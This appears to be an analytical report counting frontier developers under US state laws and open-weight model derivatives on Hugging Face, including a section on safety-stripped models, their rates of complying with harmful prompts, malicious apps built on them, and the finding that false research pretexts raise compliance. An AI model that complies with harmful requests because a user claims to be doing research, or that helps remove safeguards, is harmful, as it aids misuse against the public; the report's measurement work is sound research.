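New York will probably have the first official list of frontier developers in the United States. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and developers must register by 1 January 2027. Under the statute's text on Public.Law, the state must publish the names of developers that file. They must renew their filings every two years, or sooner if important details change, and can be fined $1,000 for each day they fail to file.

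Registration applies to developers that train, or start to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million, and that the compute total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A small laboratory owned by a large company can therefore have to register, while an independent start-up with an equally large model but little revenue does not. The requirement also covers developers based outside New York if their model is available there.

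The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register. Epoch AI estimates that two xAI models are above the compute threshold, and Google and Meta could well have crossed it without saying so. Most Chinese developers are probably below it. The published list may therefore have around five names, fewer than half of the twelve in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. Companies have to register if they have even one qualifying model, so the list will not show how many each company has.

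Illinois uses the same two thresholds and will require annual statements of corporate identity and ownership from January 2027. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the law will cover only a handful of developers. If both states enforce their rules, researchers could compare the filings, though any error in a company's estimate of its compute would probably appear in both.

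California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, longer than either, but does not create a register. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework on their own websites and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the risks from their models (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Anyone who wants a list of the companies covered has to assemble it from those websites. The list would not show whether a developer without a published framework is below the law's thresholds or breaking the law.

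## How derivatives of open-weight models are counted

No law requires people to register the derivatives they publish, so nearly every count comes from Hugging Face and depends on what uploaders write about their own models. In August 2026 the site had 151,448 recorded derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, about 4,600 times the number of models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But small models dominate the site, many derivatives are repackaged copies, and most models have hardly any users. Derivatives of models near the frontier probably number a few thousand at most.

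### How Hugging Face records descent

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a set of files with a web page. The files include a model card, a description that can begin with machine-readable labels. According to *Model Cards*, part of Hugging Face's documentation, an uploader can name the model's parent in a label called base_model, or list several parents for a merge. The site's software then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantisation, although the uploader can also state this directly. Each named parent adds a link to a family tree, and counts of derivatives come from those links.

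The label's name is a little misleading, because the parent can itself be a derivative. A user asked for a different name, to distinguish the original of a quantised model from the models combined in a merge. Hugging Face employee julien-c replied in *Add base_model* that the company used one label for fine-tunes, merges and quantisations, and had considered a finer classification but hadn't yet made one. A simple total of derivatives therefore mixes newly trained models with compressed copies unless someone separates them.

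The label also doesn't record how much the uploader changed. A fine-tune on a few hundred examples adds one to the total, and so does a model like Thomson, which took a corporate team three weeks on hundreds of chips. A merge counts as a child of each of its parents, so adding up the children of several models can count the same merge more than once.

### What distorts the totals

#### Missing labels

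*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that uploaders had named a parent for fewer than 30% of the more than 1.5 million models then on the site. Some of the rest were trained from scratch. Laufer and colleagues point out that developers often release each size of a model as its own base model, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B belong to separate families in their data, which is correct for a count of training runs. But many of the others must be unlabelled derivatives, and it is unclear how many.

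In May 2026 Hugging Face added a "Base only" filter, which, according to its *Changelog*, hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantisation. But a fine-tune whose model card doesn't name its parent model would presumably stay in the results, so the number of results isn't a reliable count of training runs.

Other labels are often missing too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that 50.8% of the models in its data had no label for their task, such as generating text or classifying images. The sample has 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below its header. The data may have been cut off there, so the percentage might not hold for the whole site.

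A large share of derivatives are unrelated to language models. In the data of Laufer and colleagues, the model with the most direct derivatives was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Anyone counting derivatives of general-purpose language models has to remove these first, often without a label showing what task a model performs.

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid annotators to record the ancestry, training methods and other details of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the site's own metadata often lacked them. Hand annotation gives good data on the models people use most, but it would be hard to do for millions.

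#### Chains of descent

A total also depends on whether it includes only a model's direct derivatives or all of its descendants. The IBM model mentioned earlier had 18 direct derivatives but 146 descendants in all. Laufer and colleagues found some families with nearly 40 generations.

The problem gets worse when an intermediary republishes a developer's model. Unsloth, a community account, publishes compressed and ready-to-train builds of other developers' models. It is the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, and many of its builds extend the Qwen family, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's build of a Qwen model may name that build as the parent. The new model would then count as Unsloth's in a tally of direct children, although its weights come from Alibaba's training run.

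The same quotation allows a rough estimate of how many models are affected. Google had 82,506 derivatives, and Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. If Unsloth ranks between Google and Meta, it has about 58,000 to 82,500 derivatives. Some of these don't come from Qwen, and Qwen's total may already include some that do, but the choice of counting rule could still change that total by tens of thousands.

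Longpre and colleagues faced a similar choice when counting downloads. They could credit a download of a fine-tuned model to whoever fine-tuned it or to the developer of the original model. They regard both methods as valid and use the second for some of their analyses. Tracing downloads back to the base model is better for studying a flaw that comes from that model, because it shows how many copies could have the flaw.

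#### Spam

Lambert and Brand track which developers' models people build on. They attribute a June 2024 spike in their data mostly to spam, which got through even though they had excluded models with five or fewer downloads. They also date Qwen's first lead in derivatives to that month. Meta then led for the second half of the year, so Qwen's June lead is probably an artefact of the spam, and its real rise came after it released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024.

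#### Repackaged copies

Hugging Face advises developers to consider putting quantised versions of a model in a separate repository and linking them to the original through the base_model metadata field. Each quantised version then counts as another derivative, although it involves no new training.

The most common format for such copies is probably GGUF, which people use to run models on their own computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Qwen published only 54 of these itself. If the total of 151,448 includes them all, they make up 19% of it, and removing them leaves about 123,000. That still overcounts newly trained models, because it includes copies in other compressed formats, for which the summary gives no numbers.

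The AI Wire also reports that repositories declaring GGUF as their software library grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for transformers, the standard library for running and training models. Some of that growth could come from better labelling, since Hugging Face encourages uploaders to declare the library. Even so, the number of repackaged copies seems to be growing faster than the rest of the site, and a total that includes them will overstate how fast people are making new models.

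### Why Qwen has so many totals

Within a single year, Hugging Face and Alibaba published totals for Qwen that differ by almost a factor of three:

| Published | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | Derivatives of the Qwen family |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | All models with a Qwen tag |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Derivatives of Qwen models |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba's own figure for derivatives |
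| December 2026 | over 170,000 | Derivatives of Qwen models |

Both March figures come from Hugging Face's spring report (2026). The December figure comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's fall report.

The totals of 113,000, 151,448 and 170,000 are probably the same count taken at three dates. Hugging Face said in August that people had been adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day since January. At that rate, the increase from 113,000 to 151,448 would take six to seven months, but the two reports came out only five months apart. The figures fit if the March report used data from around January. From August to the end of November, the same rate gives a total of about 171,000 to 177,000, close to the fall report's 170,000.

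The 200,000 figure instead counts models with a Qwen tag, which a model can have without naming a Qwen parent. Tags come mainly from the model card, but the site adds some automatically. The wider count must therefore include many derivatives whose uploaders left base_model blank, and perhaps models that only share Qwen's architecture or have some looser connection. At least some of the extra 87,000 or so probably descend from Qwen, so 113,000 was too low as a count of descendants and 200,000 may have been too high.

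Alibaba has not published the method behind its figure. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, took the figure from an emailed statement, in which Alibaba also said that Qwen had released more than 460 open models. If the number of tagged models grew at the same rate as the number of recorded derivatives, there would have been about 268,000 tagged models by August. Alibaba may therefore have used a similarly broad count and added derivatives on other sites, such as its own model repository, ModelScope, though this is a guess. A large number also helps Alibaba advertise its models to developers.

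The difference between the counts matters only for very rare properties. If each derivative independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad model would be 68% for 113,000 derivatives and 95% for 300,000.

### A stricter count

The ATOM Report, by Lambert and Brand, uses a narrower definition. It starts from about 1,500 language models by prominent developers. A derivative counts if its uploader named one of these as the parent, it has more than five lifetime downloads, and it isn't just a re-upload in a format for local use, such as GGUF or Apple's MLX.

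The filter removes most repackaged copies and all image generators, but it also removes some real derivatives. It usually excludes a fine-tune of somebody else's fine-tune, because the immediate parent isn't on the list. In the IBM family, at most 18 of the 146 derivatives could pass, and only five if all the quantisations are in excluded formats. The filter would also exclude fine-tunes that name one of Unsloth's builds as the parent. Six downloads is also a low threshold, as the spam of June 2024 showed.

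Lambert and Brand report each developer's share of each month's new derivatives. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, though the later figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. They describe Qwen's share since May 2025 as 40% or more and growing slowly. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis in which 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 were built on Chinese base models. Lambert and Brand put the Chinese share at 70% in February 2026.

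If Chinese models had 70% of the new derivatives that month and Qwen alone had 69%, then DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and all the other Chinese developers shared about one percentage point, though rounding could make it nearly two or almost zero. These companies make many of the largest open-weight models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also describes the adoption of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot as quite limited. People build mostly on Qwen's small models and very little on the models closest to the frontier.

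Qwen's 69% is also a share of a small, carefully chosen group. At 180 to 210 a day, people published 38,000 to 45,000 Qwen derivatives in the first seven months of 2026, while the number of public models on Hugging Face rose by about 530,000. On that basis, Qwen derivatives made up only 7% or 8% of the increase. Both figures can be right because most new models on the site don't name a parent, come from models outside the ATOM list, or have too few downloads to pass the filter.

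### Growth since 2020

Laufer and colleagues report that Hugging Face began recording creation dates on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date, so the site's dates can't be used to trace the number of uploads back to 2020. Longpre and colleagues were able to trace downloads further back, using the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day, which removes much of the traffic from automated software.

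The records show how derivatives went from almost nothing to a substantial part of what people use. The table gives the share of downloads for models made with each method, in a sample of the most popular models:

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Adapters and similar light fine-tuning | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

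The first big wave of derivatives came after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, when thousands of people made adapters for particular artistic styles. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. The shift towards quantisation came later, as language models grew too large for ordinary computers. Three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

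For the number of models, there are several snapshots:

| Date | Public models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | over 1.5 million |
| August 2025 | 1.88 million |
| January 2026 | 2.43 million |
| August 2026 | 2.96 million |
| End of November 2026 | over 3 million |

The increase between January and August 2026 averaged roughly 76,000 a month. Horwitz and colleagues reported more than 100,000 new models a month in early 2025, so growth may have slowed, though their figure may include models that people later deleted. 凤凰网 also reports about two million new repositories in the first ten months of 2026, but that figure isn't comparable because repositories can also hold datasets and small applications.

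### How many anyone uses

The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on the site in August 2026 had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while about 44,000 models (1.5%) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

The 85.6% figure is hard to reconcile with earlier data. In August 2025, Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads, 45% of the total. A year later, there were about 426,000 such models, according to The AI Wire's figures. A model's lifetime download total can't fall, so unless people deleted half of those models, the two sources must count downloads differently. The share of models with some real use could therefore be between 14% and 45%.

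Another widely quoted figure looks like a mistake. Hugging Face's spring report says the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats the claim as "nearly half". Longpre and colleagues report the same 49.6%, but for their sample of 2,875 models, which they built by taking the top 200 in each of 265 weeks. Someone seems to have confused the weekly top 200 with the whole sample. Downloads are still very concentrated, but less so than the spring report claims.

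Downloads are a rough measure of use. They can overstate it, and Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads an old Meta model as part of its own testing. The AI Wire reports that one small model for comparing sentences had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, while Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for all 851,000 models over five years, after removing repeats. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

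Whether to count unused derivatives depends on the risk being assessed. A derivative that nobody runs can't do harm, so it makes sense to leave it out when assessing accidental flaws. But if the risk is deliberate misuse, a single download by the wrong person may be enough to cause harm.

### Derivatives of models near the frontier

According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads on the site, and models above 100 billion account for 1%. Longpre and colleagues found that the median download in 2025 was of a model with 406 million parameters. The mean was 20.8 billion because a few users download very large models.

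Language models are larger than this suggests. Among those that Lambert and Brand track, models with at least 10 billion parameters get about a quarter of the downloads. Hugging Face's spring report also cites their finding that, among the ten most popular models in each size range, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion. Small models get most of the downloads partly because there are so many of them. Very large models may therefore account for more than 1% of language-model activity.

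Size is also an imperfect guide to how close a model is to the frontier. Qwen2.5-72B has about a ninth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 but took more than twice the training compute. A cut-off at 100 billion parameters would include derivatives of DeepSeek-V3 but exclude those of Qwen2.5-72B, while a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would exclude both.

#### Large releases that are themselves derivatives

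Even among the largest models, many releases don't come from new training runs. The AI Wire reports that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese models, as Deep Cogito had built on DeepSeek-V3 the year before. In almost every month of 2026, the largest open model came from a Chinese laboratory.

A list of large open-weight releases therefore overstates the number of separate base models. When an American company builds on a Chinese model, the result will look like an independent American training run unless the company names the parent on its model card, which links the two in the family tree.

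#### How far behind the parents are

A derivative starts with roughly the abilities of its parent, so the lag of open-weight models limits how close most derivatives can be to the frontier. In the fall report's combined ranking, according to 凤凰网, the leading open models reach the scores of the best closed models two to five months later. Epoch AI's October 2026 comparison of cyber capabilities gives a lag of six to seven months.

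The difference may be real, since open models could be further behind in hacking than in other skills. In one web-design test, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's longer lag is the better guide to the risk of cyberattacks, since it comes from tests of the relevant skills.

If a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the lag makes the count jump. For the first few months, only closed models have the capability, so there are no public derivatives to count. Then a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it, and hundreds of derivatives can follow within weeks, as happened with DeepSeek-R1. Most appear early. According to Hugging Face's spring report, interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

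If only the most capable current models are dangerous, the derivatives that matter come from a few recent parent models. In August 2026 the obvious ones were Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Kimi K3 as the largest and best-performing open-weight model at its release. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and is the first of Alibaba's top-tier models that anyone can download. Few people have the hardware to fine-tune it, but many more can run a compressed copy or fine-tune its 27-billion-parameter sibling.

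#### A rough estimate

No one has published a count of derivatives of near-frontier models. The available figures allow a rough estimate, but for the most important steps there are no direct data:

| Step | Models left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public models in August 2026 | 2.96 million | Hugging Face's count |
| Models that name a parent | under 890,000 | The 30% limit from early 2025 |
| Without GGUF conversions | under 720,000 | Qwen's 19% share of conversions, applied to every family |
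| Parent above 100 billion parameters | about 7,000 | No data; the 1% share of downloads stands in |
| Parent close to the current frontier | fewer than 7,000 | No data |
| At least 200 downloads | fewer than 1,000 to 3,200 | No data for this group; shares for the whole site stand in |

The weakest step is the fourth, which cuts the estimate a hundredfold by assuming that people make derivatives of large models in proportion to how often they download them. The 1% figure could be too high, because fine-tuning a very large model is much harder than downloading it. It could also be too low, because the downloads include huge automated traffic to tiny models that few people fine-tune. The small share of new derivatives built on models from Chinese developers other than Qwen gives some independent support for a figure around 1%.

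An estimate based on R1's derivatives gives a similar answer. R1 had 444 derivatives besides its quantisations, so it would take about 16 models as popular as R1 to reach 7,000. Few models are that popular, since R1 was the most liked model on the site in spring 2026. If five recent large models each had as many trained derivatives as R1, the total would be about 2,200. Unlabelled derivatives and later generations would add to this. A few thousand seems a reasonable upper figure for labelled derivatives near the frontier, and several hundred is possible.

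Narrowing the count greatly lowers the calculated risk. If each model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad, and the derivatives are still assumed to be independent, at least one bad model is almost certain among 890,000 derivatives. The chance is about 7% among 7,000 and 1% among 1,000.

### Which derivatives the EU treats as new models

The European Union's one-third rule gives a far smaller count, because almost no derivative on Hugging Face used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A full fine-tune uses about as much compute per token as the original training, so exceeding the threshold would take about a third as many tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, that is nearly five trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, this would take about 770,000 chip-hours and cost around $1.5 million at $2 an hour. A company could afford that, but few people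 who publish fine-tunes would spend so much.

When the original model's compute is unknown, even the lower of the rule's two fallback thresholds, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is high for an amateur. Someone modifying a model with 8 billion parameters would have to train it on almost 700 billion tokens to reach that threshold.

The Commission's rule is meant to decide who has legal duties, and sparing hobbyists makes sense for that purpose. But it greatly undercounts systems that might behave differently from their parent models, because a fine-tune that uses little compute to remove a model's refusals would not count as a new model.

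## How many safety-stripped versions exist

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals by altering the weights. By early March 2026, people had published 3,471 separately altered safety-stripped models on Hugging Face, according to the most detailed count. Merges and compressed copies bring the total to about 12,200, roughly 0.5% of the public models on the site. They probably derive from only a few hundred parent models.

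### The published counts

Testing what every model on Hugging Face refuses would take far too long, so researchers judge models mainly by their names, descriptions and labels. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for 18 safety-related keywords and had retrieved 8,608 repositories of text-generating models by 9 September 2025. One keyword was "roleplay", so the total probably includes some interactive fiction models that still refuse dangerous requests.

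*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead traced the parent models and training datasets of 17,104 candidates. A program trained on 2,436 models of known status then classified the rest. For example, it could recognise that a model fine-tuned from a stripped parent on harmful text lacked safeguards, even if the model's description didn't mention this. This gave a total of 11,598 safety-stripped models as of 1 July 2025.

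On models whose status was known, the program was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. But Lin and colleagues count any model without safeguards, including models that never had any. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are developers' original releases, such as Mistral's first 7-billion-parameter model.

The most detailed count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs. Researchers ran keyword searches, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and discarded 30% as false matches. That left 12,182 models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 178 datasets. The researchers didn't check the sorting against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown.

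NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported at the end of May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024, but did not explain how the models were found. In a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the maker of one tool says people have used it to produce more than 3,500 models since 2025.

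| Source | Date of count | Models | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, about 75% of them compressed copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models that match safety-related keywords |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Separately altered models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | The same, plus 547 merges and 8,164 compressed copies |
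| NPR | May 2026 | over 6,000 | Models altered by one method |
| The Irish Times | May 2026 | over 3,500 | Models made with one tool, according to its maker |

Adding these figures together would count many models several times, because the researchers searched the same site. The figures also can't be used to track change over time. The September 2025 count is about a quarter lower than the July count because it used a narrower definition and a different search, not because the number of models fell.

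Copies cause much of the confusion. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each altered model 2.4 times on average, but a model that one company commissioned had 73 repackaged copies, and one account's 192 models together had about 1,800. Copies may also explain the toolmaker's high figure, since 10a Labs' data suggest that people had made only about 800 separate models with that tool by early March 2026.

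One account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, so an identical search today would miss about 8% of the models it found. These counts also exclude private models and models published only on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

### Growth

The best evidence on growth comes from one source, 10a Labs, which used the same method throughout. It found that people published about 89 separately altered models a month in the 22 months to October 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months. Software that automates the alteration came out in late 2025 and accounted for more than half of the new models in early 2026. If the rate has stayed at about 338 a month, there would be about 6,500 separately altered models by December 2026,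 or over 20,000 including copies.

Comparing different sources would hide this acceleration. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new models in March 2025, including copies, while 10a Labs reports between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026. Growth between the two counts appears small, although the output of separately altered models almost quadrupled over that year.

The tenfold rise that NPR reports probably overstates growth for the opposite reason. It covers only one method, which was new in 2024 and has since become more common than all the others combined, so some of the increase comes from people switching methods.

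### Who makes them and who downloads them

Making stripped versions is fairly widespread. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had altered a model themselves, and 61% of those had published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. Only about a quarter of the accounts that alter models also repackage them.

Downloads are even more concentrated. Sokhansanj found that 1,303 accounts hosted the 8,608 repositories, with the top five accounts receiving 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 receiving 85.8%. The study's abstract instead attributes the 60.6% to the top 5% of accounts, or about 65 accounts, and 10a Labs attributes it to the top 5% of models. Both look like mistakes, since the top 65 accounts can't have fewer downloads than the top 20.

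Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of safety-stripped versions, compared with 38.4 million for one popular small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The total is incomplete because Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of the repositories.

It is unclear how many of these downloads were of compressed copies. Sokhansanj puts their share at 10.1% but attributes 21.5% of all downloads to a single account, which 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager. The 10.1% figure may leave out copies that Sokhansanj could not classify.

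### What the modified models do when asked

A model labeled as safety-stripped may still refuse requests, so Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models had roughly 14 to 70 billion parameters and came from families including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and GLM. The unmodified models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

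The test used 50 prompts asking for things such as phishing scripts, disinformation and discriminatory hiring rules. An AI model drafted them and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. GPT-5 judged whether each answer complied with the request, fully or in part. Its judgments matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers.

In the journal version of October 2025, the unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of the unsafe requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. Sokhansanj had reported 18.8% and 74.1% in the preprint a month earlier, and 10a Labs still quotes the 74.1% figure. The gap between modified and unmodified models would be slightly larger without DeepSeek's distilled model, which complied with 39% of the requests before modification. The other four unmodified models averaged about 14%.

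The test behind the 80% figure measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer would have been useful to a criminal. Most of the prompts relate to specific European or Chinese regulations, and one asks for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. The figure therefore doesn't show how often these models would help with a catastrophe.

Other tests have found a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 models without safeguards and 22 with them. The models without safeguards answered 69.3% of the prompts with no recognisable refusal, compared with 23.1% for the models with safeguards.

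In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models prompts about terrorist activity. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the two safety-stripped models among them complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Some people who want dangerous help can therefore get it from an unmodified model by lying about their reasons.

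### Applications built on them

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, to see how people use stripped versions. It found 1,643 applications that use such a model, recommend one or have one as the default. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025.

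The rise began in mid-2025, before the surge in newly altered models, so a shortage of models had evidently not been holding developers back. 10a Labs thinks easier installation explains the rise. One family of stripped models, which people can install with a single command, powers 30% of the applications.

10a Labs classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. As with the models, nobody checked the classification by hand.

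Lin and colleagues, who reviewed applications by hand, found a much lower share. Of 229 applications on GitHub, they judged 14 (6%) to be built for malicious services, all of them role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content. The difference could be due to the study's earlier date, narrower search or stricter view of what counts as malicious. The share was much higher on commercial websites, where operators can charge for access, with 43 of 52 applications offering at least one service that they considered malicious.

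Few of the GitHub applications seem to be popular. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of seven each. A low star count doesn't rule out serious harm, since a criminal can use a program without giving it a star.

### How many parents lie behind the total

None of these sources counts the distinct models that people have stripped, but the figures from 10a Labs allow a rough estimate. There can't be many more than 3,471 original models, and there would be that many only if everyone had started from a different one. In practice, people repeatedly choose the same popular models. Llama and Qwen each account for about 30% of the total, and ten families cover 76% of the altered models and their compressed copies.

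A single account altered models from 72 base-model families in 79 days, so there are probably at least 72 parent models. If people have made between five and 20 stripped versions of each parent on average, the 3,471 altered models have between about 170 and 690 parents. The five-to-20 range is a guess, but a total in the low hundreds seems reasonable. There were probably fewer training runs than parents, because one run can produce several released versions.

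Few of these parents are near the frontier. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found, because people can run them on an ordinary laptop. But *Guardrails Under Test* reports that someone has removed the refusals even from a model with about a trillion parameters. It also notes that nobody outside the developers knows whether this would work on the newest large models.

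### What they add to the count

Making a stripped version creates no new chance of a flaw arising in the parent's training. If each independent model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad, treating all 12,182 models as independent gives an 11% chance of at least one bad model. Counting only 300 parents gives a 0.3% chance.

The formula doesn't suit deliberate misuse, because the makers of these models set out to remove the refusals and the tests suggest they usually succeeded. The risk depends on how capable the parent was and how many people would use a stripped version to cause harm. Somebody who wants such a model needs only one, so a tenth version of the same parent adds little to what they can do with it, although it makes a stripped model easier to find, easier to run or harder to delete.

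Stripped versions still create many opportunities for misuse that the original models don't. A user doesn't have to invent an excuse for a dangerous request, and if the model runs on a private computer, no provider can notice the request or cut off access.

There is much less evidence that removing refusals gives a model new goals. All three tests measured how models respond to harmful requests, and none measured whether models pursue aims without being asked. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a US counter-terrorism research centre, told NPR that some stripped models cheerfully encourage users who describe violent plans, a possible sign of a broader change. But Hunter gave no measurements, and a model trained to be friendly and helpful might behave this way once its refusals are removed.

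Some methods of stripping a model involve further training, which can also change its behaviour in unintended ways, so a stripped version could have a flaw that its parent lacks. Compressed copies are unlikely to add such flaws because compression involves no training, and Lin and colleagues found that they answered harmful prompts about as often as the models they were made from (68% and 72%). Without the compressed copies, 10a Labs' data contains at most about 4,000 new draws (3,471 altered models and 547 merges).

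## What separately counted models have in common

Two models trained separately by rival companies can still have the same flaw. Their developers collect much of the same text, use similar methods and sometimes train on the output of the same third model. Counting training runs can therefore overstate the number of independent systems.

### The same weights

Copying weights creates the strongest link between models. A derivative starts with everything its parent learned, including habits nobody has noticed, and the similarity can survive a lot of further training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. One pair was Llama 3.1 70B and an image-reading version of Llama 3.2 that seems to be built on it. When both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 97% of the time.

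Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models. If they share weights, a count of training runs based on announcements is one too high.

When both models' weights are public, researchers can test for shared descent directly. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, because renumbering them along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Similar units will therefore generally be in different positions in two models that started from different random weights, while a fine-tune keeps most of its parent's units where they were. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match the units of one model to the most similar units of the other and check how closely the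 matches preserve the numbering. If the models are unrelated, the matching is random, so the researchers can calculate the exact probability that the numbering would be preserved this well by chance.

In a trial on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which make 210 pairs, the test found all 69 related pairs. It worked even for Llemma, whose developers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. That would be enough to pass the European Union's one-third threshold for counting as a new model, but the inherited weights are still easy to recognise.

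Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues' second test realigns the units first. It gives no exact probabilities, but it works despite shuffling and changes of architecture. They used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Closed models are harder to check. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that work without a suspect model's weights, using the order in which the original developer trained on its data. The tests require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models, and many developers would be reluctant to disclose their data.

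Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because the two started from different random weights. That is right for counting training runs, but a distilled model can still inherit its teacher's flaws through its training data.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on text that a teacher model wrote, or on the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 wrote. The student learns to imitate the teacher, so it will probably pick up mistakes and habits that appear in the teacher's answers, even if the two models come from different companies.

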